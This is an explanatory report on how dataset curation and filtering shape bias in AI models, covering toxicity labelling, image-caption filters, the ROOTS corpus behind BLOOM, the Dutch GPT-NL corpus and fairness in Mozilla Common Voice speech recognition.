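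The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States and paid them at least $16 an hour. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each item from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), giving about 40,000 labels. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the items. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, and Black and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. A filter trained on outsiders' labels could therefore remove too much text about some groups and too little about others.

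Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on the members' labels. Its accuracy on 669 items set aside for testing rose from 64.3% to 75.2%. The best of ten existing systems, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 69.7%, and Perspective reached 58.6%. The new model's accuracy improved for all eight groups, but unevenly, reaching 85.0% on posts about women and 67.6% on posts about Latino people. On three other datasets, its average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 64.7 to 68.0.

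Most of the gain did not depend on who supplied the labels. The same model reached 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of both groups. Training on members' labels alone added 2.9 points over outsiders' labels (about 19 of the 669 test items) and 0.3 points over the majority vote (about two items). The correct answers in the test were also members' judgements, which favours a model trained on their labels.

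Community members labeled the posts in ModelCitizens, but they did not choose the posts, which a machine had written, or decide what the ratings should measure. They also disagreed among themselves, as Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge, and a majority vote hides this disagreement. The researchers built the classifier to moderate social media and did not use it to filter a training dataset, so nobody knows how many of the pages removed from C4 it would have kept.

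## Image collections with and without English-only and quality filters

When filters remove some groups' material from a collection, one remedy is to filter less and collect more. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested this on captioned images, which are commonly filtered to keep only those with English captions. A larger, less filtered collection reproduces the imbalances of the web instead of a curator's preferences. It can help models handle images of poor homes and rare languages only if the web has enough material on them to learn from.

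### Learning from pictures and captions

Models such as CLIP learn from images from web pages paired with their captions. The caption is usually alt text, which is meant to let screen readers describe a picture to people who cannot see it. Many site owners write it for search engines instead, or leave it out. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images that did, 10.9% had something useless, such as the word "blank".

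The model has two parts. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other converts a caption into a list of the same length. The training program takes a batch of about 16,000 pairs and compares every image with every caption, which makes some 256 million comparisons. It then adjusts the model so that the two lists of a true pair become more alike and those of a false pair less alike. In SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, the loss for one image and one caption is

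loss = log(1 + exp(−z·(t·s − b)))

Here s is the similarity of the two lists, z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are numbers learned in training. The loss falls as s rises for a true pair and as s falls for a false one.

The finished model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A developer writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a stove", and the model picks the caption most similar to the image. The model can therefore identify an object only through the words that appeared next to pictures of it on web pages.

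Developers keep only English captions largely because this raises scores on the usual benchmarks, ImageNet and COCO, which both consist mostly of Western images. Some developers filter by language unintentionally. They use CLIP, which was trained on English captions, to score how well each caption matches its image, and captions in other languages tend to score lower.

Removing captions in a language also reduces coverage of the places they describe. Basu and colleagues found that South America accounted for 26.4% of the countries mentioned in one collection's Spanish captions but 1.8% of those mentioned in English captions.

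### Three versions of one collection

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured what models lose when their training data is limited to English captions. The study used three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of image-caption pairs from public web pages. One had only English captions, another had captions from the whole world in their original languages, and the third had the same worldwide images with every caption machine-translated into English. Despite the paper's title, all three had gone through a basic filter for sensitive and personal information. The researchers trained three SigLIP models on each version. Every model processed 10 billion pairs, so the amount of training cannot explain the differences. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

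| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 |
| GeoDE objects | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 |
| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 |

The English-only model tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. It labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

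On Dollar Street, the worldwide images brought almost no gain until Google translated their captions into English. The test's labels are in English, so a model trained on pictures of Brazilian kitchens described only in Portuguese is at a disadvantage. To find out what the models had learned from the images alone, Pouget and colleagues gave a simple classifier up to 25 GeoDE photographs from each country, converted into numbers by one of the models, and had it name the country of other photographs. The classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model, 37.1% with the worldwide model and 36.5% with the translated one, so the English-only model had learned much less about what different countries look like.

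The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in the poorest quarter of Dollar Street and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, so part of the narrowing probably came from a loss on the richest homes, and accuracy did fall on photographs from North America and Europe. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues obtained a much larger effect by fine-tuning on Dollar Street itself. But the models compared here were not trained on Dollar Street photographs, so they could not have benefited from learning how the project frames and labels its images.

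Tests in many languages can miss the problem. Pouget and colleagues also used Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 images with captions in 36 languages, and found no significant difference between the three versions when the captions were written in English or translated into English. Most of the images from non-Western countries seemed to them to be tourists' pictures, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

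### Finishing in English

A developer who is judged on ImageNet will not readily give up two points. Pouget and colleagues therefore tried training on translated worldwide data first and switching to English-only data near the end, as well as the reverse order and a mixture. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.84 | 70.36 |
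| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.91 | 70.33 |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.24 | 68.45 |
| Half English, half worldwide, mixed throughout | 48.31 | 69.67 |
| Worldwide only | 49.46 | 68.23 |

Pouget and colleagues recommend finishing training on English data, which restores the full ImageNet score but keeps only about two of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. The even mixture keeps 4.5 of those points and scores 0.7 points lower on ImageNet, so it looks like a better choice for anyone starting from scratch. For a developer who already has a model trained on worldwide data, adding the short English phase often takes only 50,000 training steps, compared with about 610,000 for a new model.

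Pouget and colleagues also say that a model trained first on English data cannot fully catch up through later worldwide training, but their landmark results do not really support this. A model that switched to worldwide data for the last third of its training reached 49.22%, almost the same as one trained on worldwide data throughout, although its ImageNet score fell just as far. The data used at the end of training seems to matter more than the data used at the start.

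### Ten times as many pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) took the argument for scale further by collecting 100 billion pairs, ten times as many as in the largest dataset reported before. They removed only harmful images and personal information. They trained models on all 100 billion pairs or on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained each model on 100 billion examples in total, counting repeats, so a model with the 10-billion sample went through it ten times.

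The larger collection should help most with things that are rare on the web. Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers, appears on 0.036% of the pages, or about 3.6 million pairs in the smaller collection and 36 million in the larger. When trained on the larger collection, the medium-sized model found the right Telugu caption for 30.3% of images, up from 23.3%. Its accuracy in naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph, after ten examples per country, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. On ImageNet it gained only 1.2 points.

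A model can learn where a photograph was taken without learning to recognise the objects in it. With ten times the data, the medium-sized model was slightly worse at recognising objects in those photographs (51.0% against 51.9%), and the largest was slightly better (52.6% against 51.4%). The gap between the richest and poorest homes went from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the small model, from 29.8 to 30.4 in the medium one and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the large one. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces disparities in performance. This holds for GeoDE, where the medium model's gap between regions shrank from 4.0 to 2.8 points, but the Dollar Street results barely changed.

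Training on more data did not reduce gender stereotypes. Given the labels "male" and "female" for random ImageNet pictures, the models chose "male" about 85% of the time, whether they were trained on 10 billion or 100 billion pairs. The largest model also still associated men and women with different jobs, such as "secretary" and "manager". This would be expected if the additional pages contain the same associations as the earlier ones.

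Changing the proportions of the collection did more for rare languages than enlarging it. Wang and colleagues took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of the data (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu) and repeated their pairs until each reached 1%. With the 100-billion collection, average success at matching images and captions rose from 25.0% to 29.9% in these languages and fell from 54.6% to 54.3% in the others. The same adjustment to the 10-billion collection gave 28.0% in the rare languages, which was better than the unadjusted collection ten times its size. Rebalancing has limits, though. Maori started at 0.001% of pages, and even after a roughly thousandfold increase the model found the right picture for a Maori caption only 3.8% of the time.

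### What quality filters remove

Besides filtering by language, developers discard pairs whose caption doesn't seem to match the image. Wang and colleagues compared three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each. The first was a random sample. They selected the second with CLIP and the third with a classifier they had trained on raw web data. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy, in per cent, after 30 billion training examples.

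| Pairs chosen by | ImageNet | Dollar Street objects | Dollar Street countries | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 75.7 | 50.6 | 27.5 | 55.8 |
| CLIP | 76.1 | 48.6 | 17.2 | 53.6 |
| The team's classifier | 73.6 | 52.9 | 12.2 | 29.8 |

Both filters made the models much worse at telling countries apart. But the team's classifier produced the best model for household objects, so filtering does not always hurt performance on photographs from around the world.

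Results on the fairness measures were also mixed. With the CLIP filter, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes fell from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but only because accuracy dropped more for rich homes than for poor homes. The filter also reduced the preference for the label "male" from about 81% to 64%. Wang and colleagues do not explain this drop, and the figure fluctuated considerably during training.

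Hong and colleagues audited DataComp, a benchmark for building image-caption datasets, to see whose pictures a CLIP filter discards. They used a version with 12.8 million pairs, drawn from a raw pool of 12.8 billion, and followed DataComp's own procedure by keeping the 30% of pairs that CLIP scored highest. The filter has no explicit language rule, but it kept 48% of English captions, enough to raise English from 35.5% of the collection to about 57%.

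The filter discarded captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" more often than those with other identity words, a pattern similar to the one auditors found in C4's word list. It favoured American and British news sites over those of other countries, and stock-photo sites most of all. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, a commercial program labelled 42.1% more as male than as female, and filtering raised the excess to 63.9%. Among the young, however, girls outnumbered boys and passed the filter more often.

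Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups already scarce in the raw data lose a larger share of their images. Their results by race do not fit the pattern well. CLIP associated about two-thirds of the faces with white people, but the filter kept faces from the Black and Latino groups at higher rates. It kept faces from the Asian group at the lowest rate. A program guessed all these categories from faces, which raises the same objections as FairFace's labels. The rates may also differ because some groups appear on sites with better alt text. Hong and colleagues did not train models, so their audit shows only who is left in the data.

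### Evidence in favour of filtering

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) found a benefit from filtering that tests of geography cannot detect. The paper tested 194 public models on pictures with misleading cues. One test, UrbanCars, pastes town and country cars onto town and country backgrounds, next to objects such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that identifies a pickup truck by the cow beside it will fail on pickups in cities. The paper sorts the pictures into eight groups by car, background and object, and reports each model's accuracy on its worst group.

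Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% accuracy on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a web crawl of similar size that Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole 25-point difference to curation, which goes too far because the averages cover models of different designs and DFNDR-2B's makers also enriched the data after filtering it. In closer comparisons, where models differed mainly in their training data, those trained on curated datasets still tended to do better, as did those trained on larger datasets. A model's number of parameters had almost no relationship with its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

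This is compatible with the losses Wang and colleagues measured. Captions that match their pictures may help a model connect the word "truck" with the truck rather than the field behind it. If the filter also removed most pictures from Malawi, results on UrbanCars will not show it, because the test contains only cars.

Filtering by quality score does not always improve a model. Models trained on *FineVision* (2025), an open dataset of images and text, generally did no better when items that scored low on four measures of quality were removed. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a model helps to select its own training data, and warns that such a model tends to choose examples that confirm what it already understands, which could favour majority views. The method counters this by mixing data, and the paper suggests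 that developers could also apply different levels of filtering to different groups.

Adding languages also has limits. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) counted what each additional language contributed to several datasets, starting with the largest. The number of places covered kept growing, but the share of content about culture stopped rising, since a page in a new language may well be a product listing.

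### Balancing men and women in the captions

Since neither scale nor ordinary filters reliably remove gender stereotypes, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried to remove them from the data directly. They treat representation bias and association bias as separate problems. Representation bias is a preference for one group when the picture gives no reason for it, as with the label "male" above. Association bias links a group with something else, such as an occupation:

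association bias = |P(occupation | man) − P(occupation | woman)|

Their program estimates from each image and caption whether the pair involves a man or a woman and which occupations it mentions. It then gives every pair a probability of being kept, chosen so that men and women become equally common overall and each occupation appears equally often with both. This removes about 10% of the pairs. The researchers trained more than 150 models to study the effects.

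Balancing reduced both biases, but its timing mattered for only one. The general preference for "man" depended on the data used last in training, even when that was only the final tenth. Links between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether it came first or last. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct the preference for "man" but leave much of the occupational bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

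The researchers also tried to break indirect links. A model might connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which appears with men in other images. So they balanced many related words as well, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the preference for "man" but made the links with occupations worse, probably because the program could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

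Balancing had mixed effects on accuracy at first. It mainly removed pictures of people, which improved results on classification tests that contain few people but worsened them on COCO, where over 40% of the images show people. The loss disappeared when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched to SigLIP and also filtered out captions that matched their images poorly. With these changes, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%. On COCO, the right caption was among the model's first five choices 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%.

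The stereotypes were weaker but still substantial. The researchers showed this model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the most biased occupation on FairFace's photographs, the model picked the same sex about 65% of the time, down from about 69%, which narrowed the gap between the sexes from 38.8 to 29.9 points. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but insufficient, and that developers should combine it with changes to the training method or to the model's output. In 2018, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about smaller datasets.

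### Abuse images and missing consent

Including more of the web in a dataset also brings in more of its worst material. In 2023 an investigator found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of 5 billion image-text pairs, and LAION withdrew it that December. LAION had run a classifier to detect sexual content, but it missed some of these images.

Hong and colleagues found similar gaps in DataComp's filter for sexual content. Among about 400,000 pairs from websites that a commercial service had categorised, 211 still had sexually explicit captions. That implies between 6.3 and 7.2 million in the full pool, which the researchers consider a low estimate because they read only English text and did not examine the pictures. The CLIP filter kept 11 of the 211, or 5%, compared with 30% of all pairs. Skipping that filter to preserve cultural variety would therefore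 let in about 20 times as many explicit captions, unless the developer replaced it with a better check for abuse.

Quality filters do not help with problems of ownership and consent, and may make them worse. The stock-photo sites that CLIP filtering favours sell licences for their pictures, but Hong and colleagues know of no licence that covers the pictures' use in DataComp. CLIP filtering also favours Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, and the image-text pairs from the site often show the worksheets themselves.

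Sony could ask each of FHIBE's 1,981 participants for permission, but no developer could ask everyone pictured in 100 billion web images. People could at least search a public collection for their own photographs and ask its makers to remove them. Google has not released WebLI, so the people in its images cannot do this, and outside investigators cannot check it for abuse images as they did with LAION-5B.

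## The ROOTS corpus and its volunteer-chosen sources

BigScience, a volunteer research project that ran from 2021 to 2022, started its training corpus by asking people to name good sources in their own languages, rather than by filtering a web crawl. It then used general web text to make up the shortfall. The resulting corpus, ROOTS, has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience used it to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which it released publicly in July 2022.

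In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) report that 62% of the text comes from sources the community selected and 38% from OSCAR, a collection of Common Crawl pages. The selected sources were often datasets that someone else had already built. About 11 of the 62 percentage points are computer code, which the project took in bulk from sites such as GitHub, although a bug meant that only GPL-licensed GitHub code was included. Excluding code, selected sources still make up about 57% of the text. Some of this selected text is also scraped from the web, including WuDao, which supplies a significant part of the Chinese, and Common Crawl pages in Nepali. The individual websites that volunteers suggested account for about 39 gigabytes, or 2.4% of ROOTS.

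### How a source got in

The organisers began by looking for fluent speakers of eight of the world's largest languages. On the advice of language communities, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to Indic languages. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, explains that any three fluent participants could add another language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. This rule favours languages with organised speakers. ROOTS includes Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers, but not Russian, German or Japanese.

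Volunteers proposed sources at online events of one to six hours, held between October and December 2021 (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources*, 2022). The choice of regions depended on which organisers were available. The events covered African languages (run with Masakhane, a network of African researchers), Asian languages, Basque, Latin American Spanish, and English in two parts of the world. Only 41 people submitted entries. The catalogue had 192 entries by mid-December and later grew to 252. The entries included newspapers, book collections, finished datasets, and organisations that might hold text.

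For each source, volunteers filled in a form recording who managed it, where its writers lived and what its licence allowed. If the licence was unclear, they had to judge whether training a model on the text would respect its creators' wishes. They also had to assume that a source contained personal data unless they had a good reason to think otherwise, for example that it was fiction.

These checks mostly recorded problems without solving them. Of the 192 early entries, 37% had no licence information, and volunteers thought only 13% were free of personal data. BigScience asked some owners, including the newspaper Le Monde, for explicit permission, but it could openly redistribute only 223 of the 498 finished components. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a website where anyone can search the corpus, see results as short snippets, and flag text that infringes their privacy or rights.

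The project took the text of the nominated websites from pages that Common Crawl had already saved. It started with 614 web domains and found usable text on 539. After removing noisy pages and every domain with less than two megabytes left, it kept 147 datasets. The size limit probably affected small local sites most, although BigScience had asked for nominations to make the text more geographically diverse.

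### Filters set by speakers

The selected sources supplied only about two-thirds of the text BigScience needed to use all its computing time. BigScience also wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which had relied heavily on Common Crawl. It therefore added OSCAR text, but only in the 13 languages for which it found native speakers to set the filters.

The filters targeted spam and machine-made pages and did not judge content or grammar. One of them catches repetition by counting every sequence of n characters on a page:

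repetition = occurrences of the k most common sequences / occurrences of all sequences

Here k is the square root of the number of different sequences, rounded down. Laurençon and colleagues give the example "ok_ok_good_ok" with n = 3, which has 9 different sequences, so k is 3. The three most common account for 5 of the 11 sequences (2 + 2 + 1), or 45%. Speakers used a visual tool to see which pages a given cut-off would remove, then chose the cut-off for their language. Together, the filters removed 5.2% of the Basque pages, 17.2% of the English and 48.8% of the Bengali.

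Speakers also reviewed the lists of forbidden words, following instructions that avoid the main faults of C4's list. They kept only words that always refer to pornography and removed insults, words with a medical or everyday use, and all words for race or sexual orientation. The filter removed a page only if listed words made up too large a share of it, so a single mention was not enough. It removed about 1% of pages. This design should keep most pages about gay people or sexual health, though Laurençon and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

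### Basque, from nomination to final share

The Basque sources show what an organised group could contribute. Researchers from the University of the Basque Country belonged to BigScience, and Basque had its own event. The catalogue listed 15 original Basque sources, compared with 9 for Chinese and 8 for all the Indic languages together.

The largest ready-made Basque source was probably EusCrawl. *Latxa* (2024), a paper on a later Basque model, describes it as text from 33 newswire websites. Aitor Soroa, who helped make EusCrawl, also worked on ROOTS. Volunteers added film subtitles, transcripts of talks, several Wikimedia projects, and 282 megabytes of text from four websites. Itziar Gonzalez-Dios, a native speaker, helped set the filters for the Basque part of OSCAR.

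The total came to 2.36 gigabytes, or 0.15% of ROOTS. That is still more than the corpus has in Marathi (1.78 gigabytes) or Punjabi (1.57 gigabytes), each of which has tens of millions of speakers, and more than five times what it has in its 22 sub-Saharan African languages combined.

### Whose choices these were

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) could link 365 of them to the project's published work. These contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Most of the 24 people who answered a final survey were unpaid computer scientists, and some criticised the dominance of English. The project made decisions by consensus, but when a deadline approached, its host company, Hugging Face, often used its own resources to finish the work.

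The catalogue's sources were unevenly spread across languages and countries, which McMillan-Major and colleagues attribute partly to the volunteers' own countries and languages. English and Spanish made up about half of the entries for the project's languages, and Chinese had fewer entries than Vietnamese. Spain was home to the owners or managers of 27 sources, more than any other country, and China to only 3. However, three of the 11 participants who answered a survey after the events had added sources covering almost all of the project's languages, most of which they did not speak.

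Each language's share of ROOTS depended less on nominations than on how much digital text already existed. English makes up 30.0% of the corpus, Chinese 16.2%, French 12.9% and Spanish 10.8%. Of the 46 languages, 22 are African, but together they account for about 0.03% of the text. Nominated websites mattered most in languages where someone had searched hard for them or where little other text was available. They supplied 46% of the Swahili text (from five sites) and 17% of the Spanish (from 108), but less than 1% of the English.

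The genres also reflect what institutions had digitised. The sources include parliamentary debates, United Nations documents, American patents, scientific papers, news and Wikipedia. The text for several Indian languages comes partly from government press releases and the prime minister's radio addresses. Only two of the early catalogue entries belonged to communities, even counting online ones. For Fon, a language of Benin, the only listed source is Bloom Library, a site of simple storybooks that predates the model.

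Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on medium to large digitised sources "still over-represents privileged voices and language varieties", and that they could not ask the writers of crawled pages for consent. McMillan-Major and colleagues add that their form captured dialects poorly, and that most participants seem to have already been involved with BigScience or its partners. ROOTS is therefore only partly participatory, because some speakers helped choose its languages and sources but most of the people who wrote the text had no say.

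### What BLOOM's results show

The researchers who tested BLOOM compared its translations with those of M2M, a much smaller model built only for translation. Higher scores mean that a translation more closely matches a human one.

| Language | Text in ROOTS | Into English: BLOOM | Into English: M2M | From English: BLOOM | From English: M2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 208 GB | 45.6 | 37.2 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
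| Hindi | 24.6 GB | 35.1 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| Bengali | 18.6 GB | 29.9 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Swahili | 0.24 GB | 37.4 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.09 GB | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The amount of text explains only some of this. BLOOM translates Swahili into English better than it translates Hindi, despite having about a hundredth as much Swahili text, but it can hardly translate Yoruba at all. *BLOOM* links poor translation between Swahili and Yoruba to having fewer than 50,000 tokens of each. That figure cannot be right, because the paper's table lists 90 million bytes of Yoruba, which must be millions of tokens. M2M does just as badly on Yoruba, so the problem is not unique to ROOTS.

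These translation tests did not include Basque, but a separate test did. It measured how well a simple classifier could detect grammatical features, such as number or person, from BLOOM's internal representations. Basque scored 0.62, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. English scored 0.57 against 0.43, and Yoruba scored 0.36 against 0.43, worse than guessing. The features tested differ between languages, so each score is useful mainly in comparison with random guessing for the same language.

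The main test for stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs, covered only two of the 46 languages. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as one saying that women can't drive and one saying that men can't. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. BLOOM scored 49.8% in English and 50.6% in French, and *BLOOM* takes this to suggest an overall absence of bias. But the testers asked the model which sentence was more likely or realistic, and a model that did not understand the question would also score about 50%. On HELM, a set of English tests, BLOOM was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average.

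A later study, *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023), shows why a model's competence matters here. It tested BLOOM on classifying sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The model did well in English, less well in Spanish and no better than chance in Chinese, the second-largest language in ROOTS. The English instructions may have contributed to these differences. For *SHADES*, a broader test, Mitchell et al. (2025) collected stereotypes from 37 regions and translated them into 16 languages.

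BigScience would have had to train a second BLOOM on the same amount of text from OSCAR alone to find out what the volunteers' choices contributed, and no one has published such a comparison. Akiki and colleagues note that a project using only filtered OSCAR text would have needed far fewer people, so it would have been worth knowing what the extra work achieved.

Two smaller experiments come close, but their results differ. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on equal amounts of text. The model trained on the Pile, which combines web pages with chosen sources such as academic papers, did best on general tasks. The model trained on C4 was a close second, and the one trained on OSCAR was well behind. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022) compared EusCrawl, a Basque corpus,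 with two general web crawls. People who inspected the text rated EusCrawl's higher, but models trained on it were no better at understanding Basque. Quantity and range of subject seemed to matter more than quality. Researchers, not volunteers, chose the sources in both cases, and neither experiment tested for bias.

### GPT-NL, a corpus chosen by institutions

Three Dutch public-sector bodies are building a Dutch model, GPT-NL: the research organisation TNO, the education sector's IT cooperative SURF, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. According to *The Low Countries*, the government commissioned it in 2023, partly to address bias and copyright. The project published the open part of its training data in 2026. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) count 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion mainly of German and Danish, and 232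 billion of code.

The team accepted sources that were useful, had licences allowing commercial use, and did not contain a large amount of harmful or biased text. It avoided Reddit, whose users' votes had helped define quality for GPT-3, and general Common Crawl data. It kept some Common Crawl text, about 0.1% of the Dutch tokens, from sites whose licences it had checked by hand. It left out Wikipedia because of its licence and instead used sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of facts.

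Almost two-thirds of the Dutch tokens come from municipal council documents, government papers, court rulings and parliamentary records, with the council documents alone making up 39% of the Dutch total. Another 17% comes from YouTube transcripts, which the team included partly for their variety of authors. However, the speakers in those videos used English or Spanish, and a program translated their words into Dutch. Training on this text will probably expose a model to fewer insults than training on Reddit would, but the text contains little of how Dutch people write to one another.

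Van Oort and colleagues hope their corpus will reduce bias, but they report no bias test of a model trained on it. A suitable test was available, because *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) had adapted the one used on BLOOM. A future test of GPT-NL would not isolate the effect of the public corpus, since the model also learns from about 25 billion Dutch tokens licensed from news publishers and other partners. Van Oort and colleagues knowingly kept archive material, all at least 100 years old, that contains "a lot of harmful content", because of its value for Dutch history. As precautions, they tuned the language filter separately for each source, since it tends to mistake dialect for poor Dutch, and they generally repeat riskier sources less often during training.

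Organisations shaped this selection more than speakers did. CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) reports, for example, that the national library has sat on the project's "content board" since 2024 and supplied out-of-copyright texts. Dealing with institutions makes permission easier to obtain and document than it was for BigScience, but it also leaves out people whose writing no institution keeps.

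Large developers, many of whom still use Common Crawl, show little sign of having adopted either method for their main training data. GPT-NL was in trials at five organisations in early 2026, with a public budget of €13.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. Size is one obstacle. GPT-NL's whole public corpus, including code, has about 520 billion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what the largest K2-Horizon model used in pretraining.

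## Common Voice and speech recorded by volunteers

BigScience and GPT-NL collected existing text. A speech recogniser, which turns sound into text, learns mainly from recordings paired with transcripts, and for most languages and accents people have to create these pairs. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asks volunteers to do this through its Common Voice project. Anyone can contribute, but some groups contribute far more than others.

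### Unequal error rates

Researchers usually measure a recogniser's mistakes by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

One wrong, one missing and one added word in a ten-word sentence give a word error rate of 3/10, or 30%. The measure also counts spelling differences as errors. Norwegian has two written standards, and *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a sentence in which four of the eight words differ between them. A model that recognised every word but wrote in the other standard would have an error rate of 50%. Spacing also affects the rate. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) reports a word error rate of 43% for Kikuyu, but a character error rate of only 8% when spaces don't count. Word error rates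 are therefore safer for comparing groups within one language than for comparing languages.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers in the United States as for white speakers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* They used Fair-Speech, a test set of voice commands, to compare ethnic groups, and Common Voice to compare accents. The table gives word error rates in per cent for four of the models.

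| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accent | Canadian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 11.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 3.6 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

All nine models did worst on Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors on their speech, but still three times as many as on white speakers'. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, sometimes invented text when it transcribed speakers with Indian accents, turning "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Added words accounted for half of its errors on these recordings, and the large version did worse on the recordings than the small one.

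The ethnic comparison depends on few people. All of Fair-Speech's roughly 26,500 clips were recorded by 593 paid speakers, according to *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024). *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) warns that some of its groups have too few speakers. Error rates are higher for people aged 31 to 45, for example, than for both younger and older people, for no obvious reason. Agreement among nine models does little to solve this problem, because all nine transcribed the same people. The 2020 study is better support because it found a gap in the same direction with other speakers.

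### Sentences, recordings and votes

Volunteers do nearly all the work of building Common Voice. Some gather sentences and review them, others read the sentences aloud, and others listen and vote on whether each recording matches its text. Two votes in favour approve a recording and two against reject it, according to *Pashto Common Voice* (2026). Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), who introduced the project in *Common Voice*, crowdsourced both recording and checking so that the collection could grow large and sustain itself.

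Common Voice adds a language once volunteers have translated the website and gathered enough sentences to read aloud. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) found no sign of a central policy for selecting language varieties, though Mozilla was then drafting one. Organised speakers can therefore get their language well represented, as with Basque in ROOTS. Catalan has 3,891 hours of recordings, more than English, which has 3,766. Pashto grew from 1.5 hours in mid-2023 to 2,769 at the end of 2025.

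Mozilla Common Voice's collection of read speech had reached 38,932 hours in 289 languages by December 2025, according to its *Release live* (2025). Volunteers had approved 25,886 of those hours. The June 2026 release added 598 hours, and about a quarter of the recordings were still waiting for votes.

Since October 2025, Mozilla has distributed Common Voice only through Mozilla Data Collective, a website where each dataset has a named steward and its own licence. Common Voice uses CC0, which gives up copyright and lets anyone use the recordings for any purpose. However, its datasheets forbid users to identify speakers or to share the data elsewhere, even though CC0 permits sharing.

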